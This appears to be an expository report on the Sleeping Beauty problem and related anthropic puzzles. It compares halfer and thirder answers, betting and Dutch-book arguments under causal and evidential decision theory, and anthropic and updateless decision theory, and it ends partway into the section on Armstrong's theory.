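# Treating Sleeping Beauty and other anthropic puzzles as decisions instead of probabilities

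## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and why is its probability disputed?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in philosophy and probability theory about a woman who wakes without knowing whether she has already woken once. She knows that the number of times she wakes depends on the toss of a fair coin. The question is how strongly she should believe, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Some philosophers answer 1/2 and others 1/3, and the dispute is still unresolved after a quarter of a century.

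Puzzles like this are called "anthropic" because part of the evidence is the fact that somebody exists to observe it. According to Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the physicist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974 and came to regret it, because the reasoning applies to any observer, not just human beings.

Anthropic puzzles depend on self-locating beliefs, which Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, explains as beliefs about who, when or where you are, in contrast to beliefs about what the world is like. For example, "today is Monday" is a self-locating belief, while "the coin fell heads" is a belief about the world. Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty about the day seems to affect her opinion about the coin, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

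### The experiment and the incubator

Elga (2000) made the puzzle famous in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. He credits the name to Robert Stalnaker and notes that Stalnaker learned of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

On Sunday, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. On Monday they wake her without telling her what day it is, and at the end of the day they put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. The Monday and Tuesday awakenings feel the same to her. Elga points out that the drug need not exist, as long as Beauty believes the researchers' description of the set-up.

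The researchers ask her for a credence, which is the strength of a belief on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Everyone agrees that her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, but people disagree about her credence when she wakes.

In the incubator variant, which Bostrom introduced, a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world and creates either one person in one room or two people in two rooms. Everyone it creates knows how the machine works but not which room they are in. In Bostrom's version, heads produces the second person. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, has tails produce the second person instead, to match Sleeping Beauty, where tails means two awakenings. The examples below follow his convention. The two puzzles have the same structure, with two differences that will matter later. The people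 in the incubator did not exist before the toss, so unlike Beauty they have no earlier opinion about the coin to keep. And after tails they are two separate people, whereas Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are arguably the same person.

### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga labels the three situations a newly woken Beauty might be in. H1 is heads and Monday, T1 is tails and Monday, and T2 is tails and Tuesday. She is in H1 exactly when the coin fell heads, so her credence in H1 is her credence in heads. Elga then argues in two steps that she should give all three equal credence.

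If someone told Beauty that the coin had landed tails, she would know that she was in T1 or T2. The two feel identical to her, and the same statements about the world at large are true in both, so she has no reason to favour either. Hence P(T1) = P(T2).

Suppose instead that someone told her it was Monday, so she is in H1 or T1. Elga observes that the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, because they wake her on Monday whatever the result. The timing of the toss should make no difference to what she believes, so we may imagine that it hasn't happened yet. Her credence that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads ought to be 1/2. Hence P(H1) = P(T1).

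Three equal credences that sum to 1 are 1/3 each, and the credence in heads is 1/3.

Elga's answer is odd because Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she has since learned nothing that rules out any way the world might be. She knew all along that she would wake. Elga accepts this and draws the lesson that her credence can change because her position in time, which had no bearing on the coin on Sunday, becomes relevant when she wakes. Heads has probability 1/2 if today is Monday and 0 if today is Tuesday, and her credence is a weighted average of the two: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3. He also acknowledges that his answer violates a principle proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, under which a person who is certain that she will hold some credence tomorrow, without new information or any mental mishap in between, ought to hold it today.

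### Lewis's argument for 1/2

In his 2001 reply to Elga, David Lewis agreed that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence but rejected the other step of Elga's argument. He held that a credence should change only in response to relevant new evidence. Beauty was sure on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin fell, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The two tails awakenings get 1/4 each.

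Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence if Beauty learns that it is Monday. This rules out T2, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is now two-thirds confident that a fair coin still to be tossed will come up heads. Lewis accepted this too. He held that learning it is Monday gives her information about the future that people facing a coin toss do not normally have, so the usual rule of matching credence to the known chance does not apply.

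Armstrong lists three claims that all seem right but are inconsistent: heads should have probability 1/2 when Beauty wakes, it should have probability 1/2 once she learns it is Monday, and she should revise her beliefs in the standard way when she learns this. Elga rejects the first claim and Lewis the second. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, calls both of their answers mistaken and proposes a hybrid that keeps the probability at 1/2 before and after Beauty learns it is Monday, which seems to violate the standard rule for revising beliefs.

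That rule, called conditionalization, says that when you learn a fact, your new credence in a claim should equal the credence you previously gave it on the supposition of that fact. It works well for questions whose answers don't change, such as the atomic number of lead, but badly for questions whose answers change with time. Someone who conditionalizes never drops a certainty, yet anyone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should drop that certainty once noon arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* reports a general consensus that the rule needs some amendment for beliefs of this kind and describes several rival amendments. These differ over how an earlier self's beliefs should carry over to a later one, so the dispute about Beauty recurs as a dispute over which amendment to adopt.

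Bradley, who agrees with Lewis that the answer is 1/2, illustrates the halfer intuition with a rollercoaster. At the start of the ride, you can see the top of the loop and are certain you will reach it. When you get there, you learn "I am now at the top". Bradley thinks this can't change your opinion about anything except where you are, and that the same is true of Beauty's waking. Unlike the rider, though, Beauty has lost track of where she is in the experiment, and the dispute is almost entirely about whether that matters.

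### Two general rules

The answers 1/2 and 1/3 come from two general rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world. Armstrong states them in a form that covers both Sleeping Beauty and the incubator problem.

Halfers follow the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which starts from non-anthropic probabilities. These are the probabilities of each possible world, judged without using the fact that one exists or is awake. For a fair coin, they are 1/2 and 1/2. Within each possible world, the observer then reasons as if she had been picked at random from the observers who exist there.

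The self-indication assumption (SIA) has her reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers she might be, across all the possible worlds together. Heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday each belong to a world with non-anthropic probability 1/2, so each gets the same weight. This is the thirder's rule. (Bostrom uses the name SIA for a separate principle, that one's existence favours hypotheses with many observers. Armstrong's SIA is that principle and SSA combined.)

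| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA (halfer) | SIA (thirder) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads and Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails and Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday, supposing tails | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Heads, supposing Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Both answers are harder to accept when tails leads to more awakenings. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) describes an extreme version, also Bostrom's, in which tails means a million awakenings on successive days. A thirder who wakes gives heads a credence of 1 in 1,000,001. She is almost certain of tails, though the coin is fair and her only evidence is that she is awake, which she knew she would be. A halfer who wakes keeps a credence of 1/2, but if she then learns that this is the first day, she becomes almost certain of heads, even if nobody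 has tossed the coin yet.

A further difficulty for SSA is that it requires deciding who counts as an observer, a set Bostrom calls the reference class. In the incubator case, suppose you know that you are in Room 1, which the machine fills however the coin lands. If tails would have put another person in Room 2, SSA makes your credence in heads 2/3. If tails would have put a rock there, your credence in heads is 1/2, because you could not have found yourself to be a rock. So the answer depends on what might be in a room you know you are not in. A rock is clearly not an observer, but Bostrom lists harder cases, such as a chimpanzee, a person who has never heard of the experiment, and a superintelligent computer. SIA gives 1/2 whatever goes into Room 2. Bostrom nonetheless rejects SIA because he finds it implausible that merely existing should be evidence that there are many observers.

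### Why repetition does not help

People can settle an argument about an ordinary coin's probability by tossing it many times and counting the results. Elga mentions this approach as the quick case for 1/3, before giving his own argument. If the researchers run the experiment 1,000 times, the coin lands heads about 500 times and tails about 500 times, so they wake Beauty about 1,500 times. About 500 of these awakenings, or a third, follow heads.

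But the same record supports the other answer. Abramowitz imagines that the researchers ask Beauty for a plain guess at each awakening, and that she always says "heads". She is right in about a third of her guesses and about half of the experiments, because a tails experiment contains two guesses. Anyone can check that both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and somebody has to decide whether two wrong guesses about one toss count as two errors or one.

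A thirder can say that we should count awakenings, because the researchers ask their question at an awakening. A halfer can say that the two awakenings after tails are not independent trials, since one toss produced both, and that counting them separately is like polling the same voter twice. The data favour neither reply. Armstrong adds that treating probability as a measure of belief instead of a long-run frequency does not settle the dispute. A well-calibrated believer who gives something a probability of 1/2 expects to be wrong half the time, but that could mean in half of her estimates or in half of the experiments.

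### From belief to action

It seems that Beauty must settle her credence before she can decide what to do, because under the standard account of rational choice, expected utility, an agent's choice depends on both her credences and her wants. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. For each available act, she multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products. She then picks the act with the highest total.

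If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes twice, and because she can't tell the awakenings apart, she will make the same decision at both. Decision theorists disagree about whether she may take this link into account when she chooses. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent counts only what her act causes. Beauty's choice on Monday doesn't cause her choice on Tuesday, which she makes afresh with no memory of Monday, so she leaves Tuesday's choice out. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent prefers the act that would be the best news to learn she had done, including what it indicates about choices she doesn't cause. If Beauty accepts an offer now, that is excellent evidence that she accepts it at her other awakening, so she counts both.

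This report uses a simple bet from Armstrong to test these ideas throughout. Every time Beauty wakes, she may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails and nothing if it fell heads. The problem is to find the most she should pay for each coupon.

If each pound is worth as much to Beauty as the last, as Armstrong assumes, then under CDT the highest price she should accept equals her credence in tails. That is 50p for a halfer and about 67p for a thirder, so here the price reveals her credence. Abramowitz objects to the assumption in general, with good reason when a gambler repeatedly stakes her whole fortune, but it makes little difference when the stake is a few pence.

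A halfer who follows EDT reckons that, at price *x*, there is a probability of 1/2 that the coin fell tails and she gains 1 − *x* twice, and a probability of 1/2 that it fell heads and she loses *x* once. Her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, which is positive when *x* is below 2/3. She therefore pays up to about 67p, the same as a thirder who follows CDT. Armstrong notes that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT usually make the same decisions. An observer therefore can't work out what Beauty believes about the coin from her purchases, or what she would pay from that belief alone.

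If credence does not determine action, Beauty would still not know whether to buy the coupon, even if the dispute were settled in favor of 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong therefore proposes to analyze the purchase directly, using only what halfers and thirders already agree on: the coin is fair as seen from outside, the awakenings are identical, and Beauty has certain preferences. His anthropic decision theory, an application of Wei Dai's more general updateless decision theory, is an attempt to work out what she should pay for the coupon without first settling what she should believe.

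## Can bets show which probability is right?

One way to test a person's credences is to see which bets they lead her to accept. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to her, that together guarantee a loss. If a bookmaker can sell her one, something is wrong with how she evaluates bets. Some philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute by looking for a Dutch book that halfers would accept but thirders would not, or the reverse.

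Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, proposed a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, before Beauty goes to sleep, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins her £15 if the coin lands tails and loses her £15 if it lands heads. Each time she wakes, he offers her another bet, which wins her £10 on heads and loses her £10 on tails. A halfer's credence in heads is 1/2 both on Sunday and on waking, so she considers each bet fair. If each prize were a penny larger, she would prefer taking the bets to declining them.

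| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −£15 | +£15 |
| Monday awakening | +£10 | −£10 |
| Tuesday awakening | no bet | −£10 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

She loses £5 either way, because after tails she takes the losing bet twice.

A Dutch book proves nothing if the bookmaker uses information that Beauty lacks, because anyone who had already seen the coin could take money from a rational bettor. Hitchcock's bookmaker avoids this problem by sleeping and waking on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss. He can't tell one awakening from another either, so he has to offer the same bet at each.

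Joseph Halpern argues that thirders are also open to a Dutch book, but his argument fails this requirement. On Sunday the thirder takes a bet that wins £15 on heads and loses £15 on tails. On Monday she takes one that wins £10 on tails and loses £20 on heads, which she considers fair because her credence in tails is now 2/3. She again loses £5 either way, but only if the bookmaker doesn't offer the second bet again on Tuesday. Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* that if he did, she would finish £5 ahead after tails. And if she knew that he only came on Monday, she would know it was Monday when he arrived. Her credence in tails would drop to 1/2 and she would turn the bet down.

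Hitchcock's own bets pass the test, but they work only against a halfer who follows CDT. She considers this one bet alone and expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. A halfer who follows EDT counts both bets after tails, so she expects ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and refuses. Frank Arntzenius had already made this point about EDT halfers in 2002. A thirder who follows CDT also refuses, because she expects ⅓ × 10 − ⅔ × 10, or about −3.

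So Beauty can avoid the sure loss by changing either her credence or her decision theory. The bets test the two together, and a failure does not show which is wrong. Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, go further and deny that Beauty's credences should track her fair betting odds at all. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* rejects that response but still argues that being exposed to Dutch books does not make a halfer irrational.

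### Four prices for one coupon

Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 on tails and is on sale at every awakening, makes the joint test clearer. Beauty adds up the money from both awakenings. (If she cared only about the self who is awake now, some of these prices would change.) She should pay at most £*x*, the price at which her expected gain is zero.

| Beauty's position | Expected gain, as she reckons it on waking | Highest price |
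|---|---|---|
| Halfer, CDT | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x* | 1/2 (50p) |
| Halfer, EDT | ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 3*x*/2 | 2/3 (67p) |
| Thirder, CDT | ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = ⅔ − *x* | 2/3 (67p) |
| Thirder, EDT | ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = 4/3 − 5*x*/3 | 4/5 (80p) |

Judging which price is right requires a standard that does not presuppose either credence. The usual standard is the policy that Beauty would choose before the experiment begins, which the literature calls "ex ante optimal". On Sunday, halfers and thirders agree that heads has probability 1/2 and that tails means two purchases. The expected gain from always buying is therefore the same as the one the EDT halfer calculates, and it is positive at prices up to 67p.

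By this standard, a halfer who follows CDT is too cautious. She turns down coupons at 60p, though always buying at that price would earn her an average of 10p per experiment. A thirder who follows EDT pays too much. If she buys at 80p, she loses 80p after heads and gains only 40p after tails, an average loss of 20p.

The thirder who follows EDT overpays because she counts the second awakening twice. Because tails contains two awakenings, her credence in tails is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and she then doubles her winnings after tails for the same reason. The error in the odds she accepts grows with the number of awakenings. If tails led to *n* awakenings, the best advance plan would be to pay up to *n*/(*n* + 1), but she would pay up to *n*²/(*n*² + 1). With ten awakenings, she would pay up to 99p instead of 91p.

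### Which combinations a bookmaker can exploit

Briggs generalised these observations in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010). A halfer who follows CDT is sure to lose money on Hitchcock's bets. Briggs devised a different set of bets against a thirder who follows EDT, which Zhang (2026) reprints in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*. On Sunday she can win £15 on heads or lose £15 on tails. At each awakening she can win £5 on tails or lose £20 on heads. On waking, she counts the winnings from both tails bets and expects ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 20 = 0 from accepting, so any small extra payment would make her accept. She loses £5 overall whether the coin lands heads, when she wins £15 and loses £20, or tails, when she loses £15 and wins £5 twice.

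Briggs also proved that no Dutch book works against the other two combinations, the thirder who follows CDT and the halfer who follows EDT. Both accept a bet on waking exactly when the following sum, taken over the possible worlds, is positive:

Σ (non-anthropic probability of the world) × (number of awakenings in it) × (net winnings from one bet)

When adding up the expected gain from a bet, a thirder accounts for the number of awakenings in her credence, while an EDT halfer accounts for it in her winnings because she assumes that she makes the same choice every time. The total is also what Beauty would have expected, on Sunday, to gain from taking the bet at every awakening. Each of these agents therefore accepts only bets that looked profitable in advance, and bets that each have a positive expected gain cannot add up to a certain loss. Milano argues in *Bayesian Beauty* that the thirder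 is also safe because the 1/3 answer satisfies the ordinary rules for revising beliefs once we represent the problem correctly.

Lewis's halfer, whose credence in heads rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, is vulnerable to a separate Dutch book. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, doubted that Hitchcock's argument succeeds and built a new one, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet. Suppose that on Sunday she accepts a bet that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. On Monday, after learning the day, she accepts one that wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails, which is fair at a credence of 2/3. She loses £5 whichever way the coin lands. She bets only once during the experiment, so there is no bet at a second awakening for CDT and EDT to treat differently, and she loses under either theory.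 These bets don't work against Bostrom's hybrid, which keeps the credence in heads at 1/2 on Monday.

### When the awakenings look different

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer dropped that assumption and found a Dutch book against EDT that works whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder.

In his variant, Beauty always wakes on both days, and all she learns on waking is the colour of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The four combinations each have probability 1/4.

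On Sunday the bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the Tuesday coin comes up "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he sells her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the Tuesday coin came up "opposite". He offers nothing when she wakes in a grey room. He needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
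|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday bet | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday bet | none | +9 | +9 | none |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected gain of 1, so it is attractive to everyone. If Beauty then wakes in a white room, she can rule out "black, then grey", which leaves three possibilities. Each contains exactly one white awakening out of two, so halfers and thirders agree on a credence of 1/3 for each, and therefore 2/3 that the coin came up "opposite". If she follows CDT, she expects ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 from the bet and declines it.

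If she follows EDT, she treats accepting in the white room as strong evidence that she also accepts in the black room, where she would face the same decision with the colours swapped. She therefore expects to win 9 twice if the coin came up "opposite", so her expected gain is now ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4. She accepts, and by the same reasoning she would accept in a black room. Yet on Sunday she would have expected to lose ½ × 24 − ½ × 18 = 3 by always accepting.

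Conitzer traces the mistake to a selection effect. A bet in a black room loses money in only one of the four cases, "black, then grey", and she can rule that case out because she sees white walls. She therefore counts the black-room bets that win and leaves out the one that would lose. Conitzer says the EDT halfer makes two errors in the original problem, and they cancel. She counts the payoff too many times in a world with several matching awakenings, and she gives that world too little credence. Here nobody disputes the credences, so nothing cancels the error in the payoffs.

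A defender of EDT can reply that Beauty's choice in a white room need not be evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer grants that we could add details to make this true, such as a brain scan showing that she uses separate parts of her brain in the two rooms. But we could also add a scan showing that colour doesn't influence her choices, and a theory that leads to a sure loss in that case already has a problem. The link between her choices doesn't have to be strong, either. Accepting looks better to her whenever it raises the probability that she accepts in the other room by more than a third, because her expected gain is 6 times that increase, minus 2.

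The problem doesn't depend on memory loss either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike and share a bank account. One wakes in the white room and the other in the black room. If they both follow EDT, the same bets lose them money. He is more cautious about this version because it is less clear that a group's loss shows any member to be irrational. Bovens and Rabinowicz discuss another group Dutch book, against three rational players wearing black or white hats, and connect it to the controversy over Beauty.

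### Defending 1/2 by rejecting causal decision theory

Zhang's March 2026 paper instead defends the halfer answer, partly to protect the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics from critics who said it gives a different answer from the classical puzzle. Zhang rejects the count of awakenings as evidence for 1/3 by comparing it to a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. About a third of the winnings come from heads, but nobody would conclude that heads has probability 1/3.

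Zhang accepts Briggs's results on betting and gives three reasons why Beauty should not follow CDT in this problem. If Zhang is right, Hitchcock's bets are no longer a problem for the halfer, and Briggs's bets count against the thirder.

Zhang writes that causal decision theory (CDT) normally applies when the other factors in a decision are already in the past and the agent cannot change them. If today is Monday, Beauty's Tuesday choice has not happened yet, and both halfers and thirders think Monday is the likelier day. But this is the wrong test, because CDT evaluates an act by what it causes, and a later event need not be an effect of the act. Beauty's Monday choice cannot influence her on Tuesday, because the drug erases her memory of it.

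Another reply is that the CDT halfer can avoid the loss by not taking part. Suppose she gives probability *q* to accepting Hitchcock's bet at her other awakening. Leaving the sweeteners aside, she expects to lose 5*q* whether she accepts now or not, and Zhang says a rational person would refuse to enter an experiment where both options lose money. But she expects to lose by refusing only because she thinks she might accept on the other day. If she refuses on both days, *q* is zero and she loses nothing. The bets also did not include the option of walking out, and if Beauty needs it to protect herself from her own later choices, that is a reason to distrust the way she makes them.

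In Zhang's remaining argument, tails leads to 100 awakenings. Beauty is then more likely to vary her choices, which fits CDT better than EDT, but a CDT halfer who always accepts the bet now loses £985 after tails. Zhang concludes that CDT must be the wrong theory for the case. However, a thirder who follows CDT has a credence in heads of 1/101 and rejects the bet. The loss comes from combining CDT with a credence of 1/2, so a thirder could use the same example to argue against the 1/2.

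The paper does not answer Conitzer's Dutch book against EDT. It also adopts Lewis's view that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns it is Monday. With that credence, Zhang's halfer is vulnerable to Draper and Pust's bets even if she follows EDT.

### Growth of wealth instead of expected winnings

All these arguments assume that Beauty wants to maximize her expected winnings. Abramowitz rejects this assumption, using the example of a coin that multiplies your wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Each toss raises your expected wealth by 5%, but one head and one tail leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you started with. If you keep staking everything, you will almost certainly be ruined in the long run.

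Abramowitz has Beauty bet a fraction of her wealth at even odds and looks for the fraction that makes her wealth grow fastest over many repetitions, a rule known as the Kelly criterion. Let *b* be the fraction she stakes on tails at each awakening. One heads experiment and one tails experiment together multiply her wealth by (1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)², which is greatest at *b* = 1/3. A heads experiment then leaves her with 2/3 of her wealth and a tails experiment with 16/9 of it, so together they increase it by about 18.5%. On Sunday she should stake nothing, because she would be betting on a fair coin at even odds. If she instead maximized her expected wealth, she would stake everything at each awakening, and the first wrong guess would leave her with nothing.

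Beauty can reach the 1/3 stake in two ways. She can calculate it on Sunday, giving heads a probability of 1/2 and counting two bets after tails, or on waking, giving heads a credence of 1/3 and counting only the current bet. Either way, she maximizes the same quantity, up to a constant factor. Briggs's result rests on the same agreement, but with sums of money instead of wealth multipliers.

Abramowitz then proves that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow. She takes a Sunday bet only if its heads multiplier times its tails multiplier exceeds 1, and a waking bet only if its heads multiplier times the square of its tails multiplier exceeds 1. Multiplying these results together for all the bets she takes gives her final wealth after heads times her final wealth after tails, each as a multiple of her starting wealth. Since that product exceeds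 1, she can't lose money in both cases.

A halfer can lose money whether the coin lands heads or tails. On Sunday she accepts a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and takes slightly more than a third of it on heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts another bet that increases her wealth by half on heads and takes slightly less than a third of it on tails. After heads, she ends with slightly less than she started with. After tails, she wakes twice and loses the second bet both times, so she ends with about 8/9 of her starting wealth.

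This proof assumes that the halfer judges each waking bet alone, as CDT recommends. If she follows EDT and counts both of the bets she would make after tails, she accepts the same bets as the thirder, so Abramowitz's proof of safety covers her too. The best stakes follow the same pattern as the coupon prices. At even odds, a halfer who judges each waking bet alone stakes nothing. A halfer who counts both bets stakes 1/3 of her wealth, as does a thirder who judges each bet alone. A thirder who counts both stakes 3/5, and her wealth grows by only 2.4% over one heads and one tails experiment, instead of the 18.5% she would get by staking 1/3. Measuring growth instead of winnings corrects a fault in how these arguments treat large stakes, but the bets still can't test the credence separately from the decision theory.

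### Games in which a wrong belief earns more

In *De se belief and rational choice* (2013), James Shaw designed a game in which thirders seem to do worse than halfers under both decision theories. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) describes it in detail ("de se" beliefs are self-locating ones). Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and each time she presses Left or Right. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she receives $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she mixes the two, she receives $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right.

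Always pressing Left has an expected payout of ½ × 400 + ½ × 100 = $250. Always pressing Right pays $200. A thirder wakes with a credence of 1/5 in heads, 1/5 in tails and Monday, and 3/5 in tails and a later day. Suppose she follows CDT and is sure that she presses the same button at all her other awakenings. If she presses Left at the others, she expects $160 from pressing Left now and $180 from pressing Right. If she presses Right at the others, she expects $180 from Left and $200 from Right. Right is better by $20 in both cases, so she presses it every time, while a halfer presses Left and gets the higher expected payout.

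Conitzer doubts that this is evidence about credences, because the same failure occurs in a game without a coin. Beauty always wakes three times. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. If her other two presses are both Left, switching to Right raises her payout from $200 to $300. If they are both Right, pressing Right again raises it from nothing to $100. So under CDT she presses Right each time and collects $100, though pressing Left each time would have earned her $200. Halfers and thirders agree about every probability in this game. She does badly because she cannot coordinate with her other selves.

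He then adds a biased coin. With probability 99% Beauty plays the game just described, and with probability 1% she instead receives $100 for each press of Left. If her credences are correct, she presses Right and her expected payout is $99. If she had the odds backwards, she would press Left and her expected payout would be $201. Her belief would still be wrong, even though it more than doubled her expected payout.

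Conitzer removes the coordination problem by considering only what he calls additive games. In these, Beauty's choices don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows later, and the amount each choice adds to the total payoff doesn't depend on her other choices. He proves that a thirder who follows CDT always carries out the best advance plan in such a game, even if her awakenings look different from one another. This works because the expected total is a sum over awakenings, each weighted by the probability of the coin result that produced it, and a thirder's credences are proportional to those weights.

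A halfer who follows CDT can choose the option with the lower expected payout. Suppose that Left pays 3 at an awakening after heads, Right pays 2 at each awakening after tails, and neither pays otherwise. At each awakening, she expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she chooses Left. But always choosing Right has an expected total payout of 2, against 1.5 for always choosing Left. A halfer who follows EDT chooses Right in this game, but chooses wrongly in additive games like the one with the coloured rooms.

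This is the best result for thirders in the betting literature, but it concerns the combination of a 1/3 credence and causal decision theory, not the credence alone. It also relies on the best advance plan as the standard of success. Conitzer notes that a determined halfer can reject that standard. She may say that once she is awake, she should do what is best by her current beliefs, even if she would have planned something else on Sunday.

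Conitzer considers one way to make Beauty's actions reveal her beliefs unambiguously. She is paid in chocolate as soon as she chooses, and she cares only about the next few minutes. In an additive game, her other awakening then doesn't affect her choice under either CDT or EDT. For a coupon that pays out if the coin landed tails, she would give at most half of the prize if she is a halfer and two-thirds if she is a thirder. But Conitzer suspects that such a restricted case can't show much that the original puzzle doesn't, and the coupon example supports him. If the coupon costs 60% of its prize, buying it makes a profit on average over all awakenings, but a loss on average if we pick one awakening at random from each experiment. To say which price is right, we would have to choose between these two ways of averaging, which is what halfers and thirders already disagree about.

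## How does anthropic decision theory choose without an anthropic probability?

In anthropic decision theory (ADT), the choice between these two ways of averaging depends on Beauty's preferences. If she wants as much money as possible, her winnings from two awakenings add up, and a coupon at 60p is a good buy. If she cares only about how well an average awakening goes, 60p is too much to pay. Given the fair coin and her preferences, ADT determines the most she should pay without assigning any credence to heads when she wakes.

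### Choosing a policy without updating

The idea began with the computer engineer Wei Dai, who thought that choosing a reference class was a serious problem for anthropic reasoning. In an email thread, *no need for anthropic reasoning* (2001), he imagined a machine without consciousness, built to achieve a goal. Most proposed reference classes exclude such a machine, yet it could still use a theory of the universe. Dai suggested that an agent can decide by considering what would happen if all instances of it made the same choice.

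Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) developed this into a general theory, later called updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai represents an agent's decision procedure as a program, S, which takes everything the agent remembers and observes as its input, X, and returns a decision, Y. He also treats the universe as a program, which may run S in several places. S returns the same output everywhere the universe runs it on X. The agent therefore finds all those places, works out what would happen under each possible output, and returns the one with the best result.

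The agent usually doesn't know which program the universe is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates. For each possible output Y, it estimates the probability of every combined history E of those candidate programs. It then picks the Y that maximizes

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where P_Y(E) is the probability of the history if the output is Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values that history.

Sleeping Beauty's experiment has two equally likely possibilities. In one, her decision procedure runs once, and in the other it runs twice on the same input. If she compares buying with refusing across both possibilities, she gets the same answer as when she plans on Sunday, which is to buy at any price below 2/3. She doesn't need a probability that today is Monday, because her procedure gives the same output on both days.

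Dai's agent never revises its initial probabilities based on what it observes. On receiving X, it can ignore any candidate that never runs S on X, but only if its output makes no difference there. In many situations it acts like an agent that updates. In Dai's example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red and receives a score for accuracy. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as an agent that updates after each draw would.

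The two approaches give different answers when a decision made after one observation affects worlds in which the agent never makes that observation. Dai illustrates this with the Counterfactual Mugging puzzle. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that it would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated on it keeps its $100. An updateless agent compares the policies of paying and refusing using the coin's initial probabilities, finds that paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and pays.

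Because of this difference, Beauty also avoids Conitzer's bets in the coloured rooms. When an EDT agent sees white walls, she discards the case "black, then grey" and so leaves a losing bet out of her calculation. An updateless agent keeps that case at its initial probability, so she declines, as she would have planned on Sunday.

Dai later found a flaw in his first version, which the LessWrong forum's reference page *updateless decision theory* describes as a failure to coordinate. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each wins a prize only if they choose different options. An agent that looks for the best output for "1" alone has no reason to prefer either option. Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy that gives an output for every possible input, so it can assign one option to "1" and the other to "2".

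### From updateless to anthropic decision theory

*Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) applied this approach to copies and memory loss, and Armstrong published a revised version in 2017. His announcement, *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"* (2017), describes ADT as a piece of UDT for anthropic problems that he can justify with fewer and more natural assumptions.

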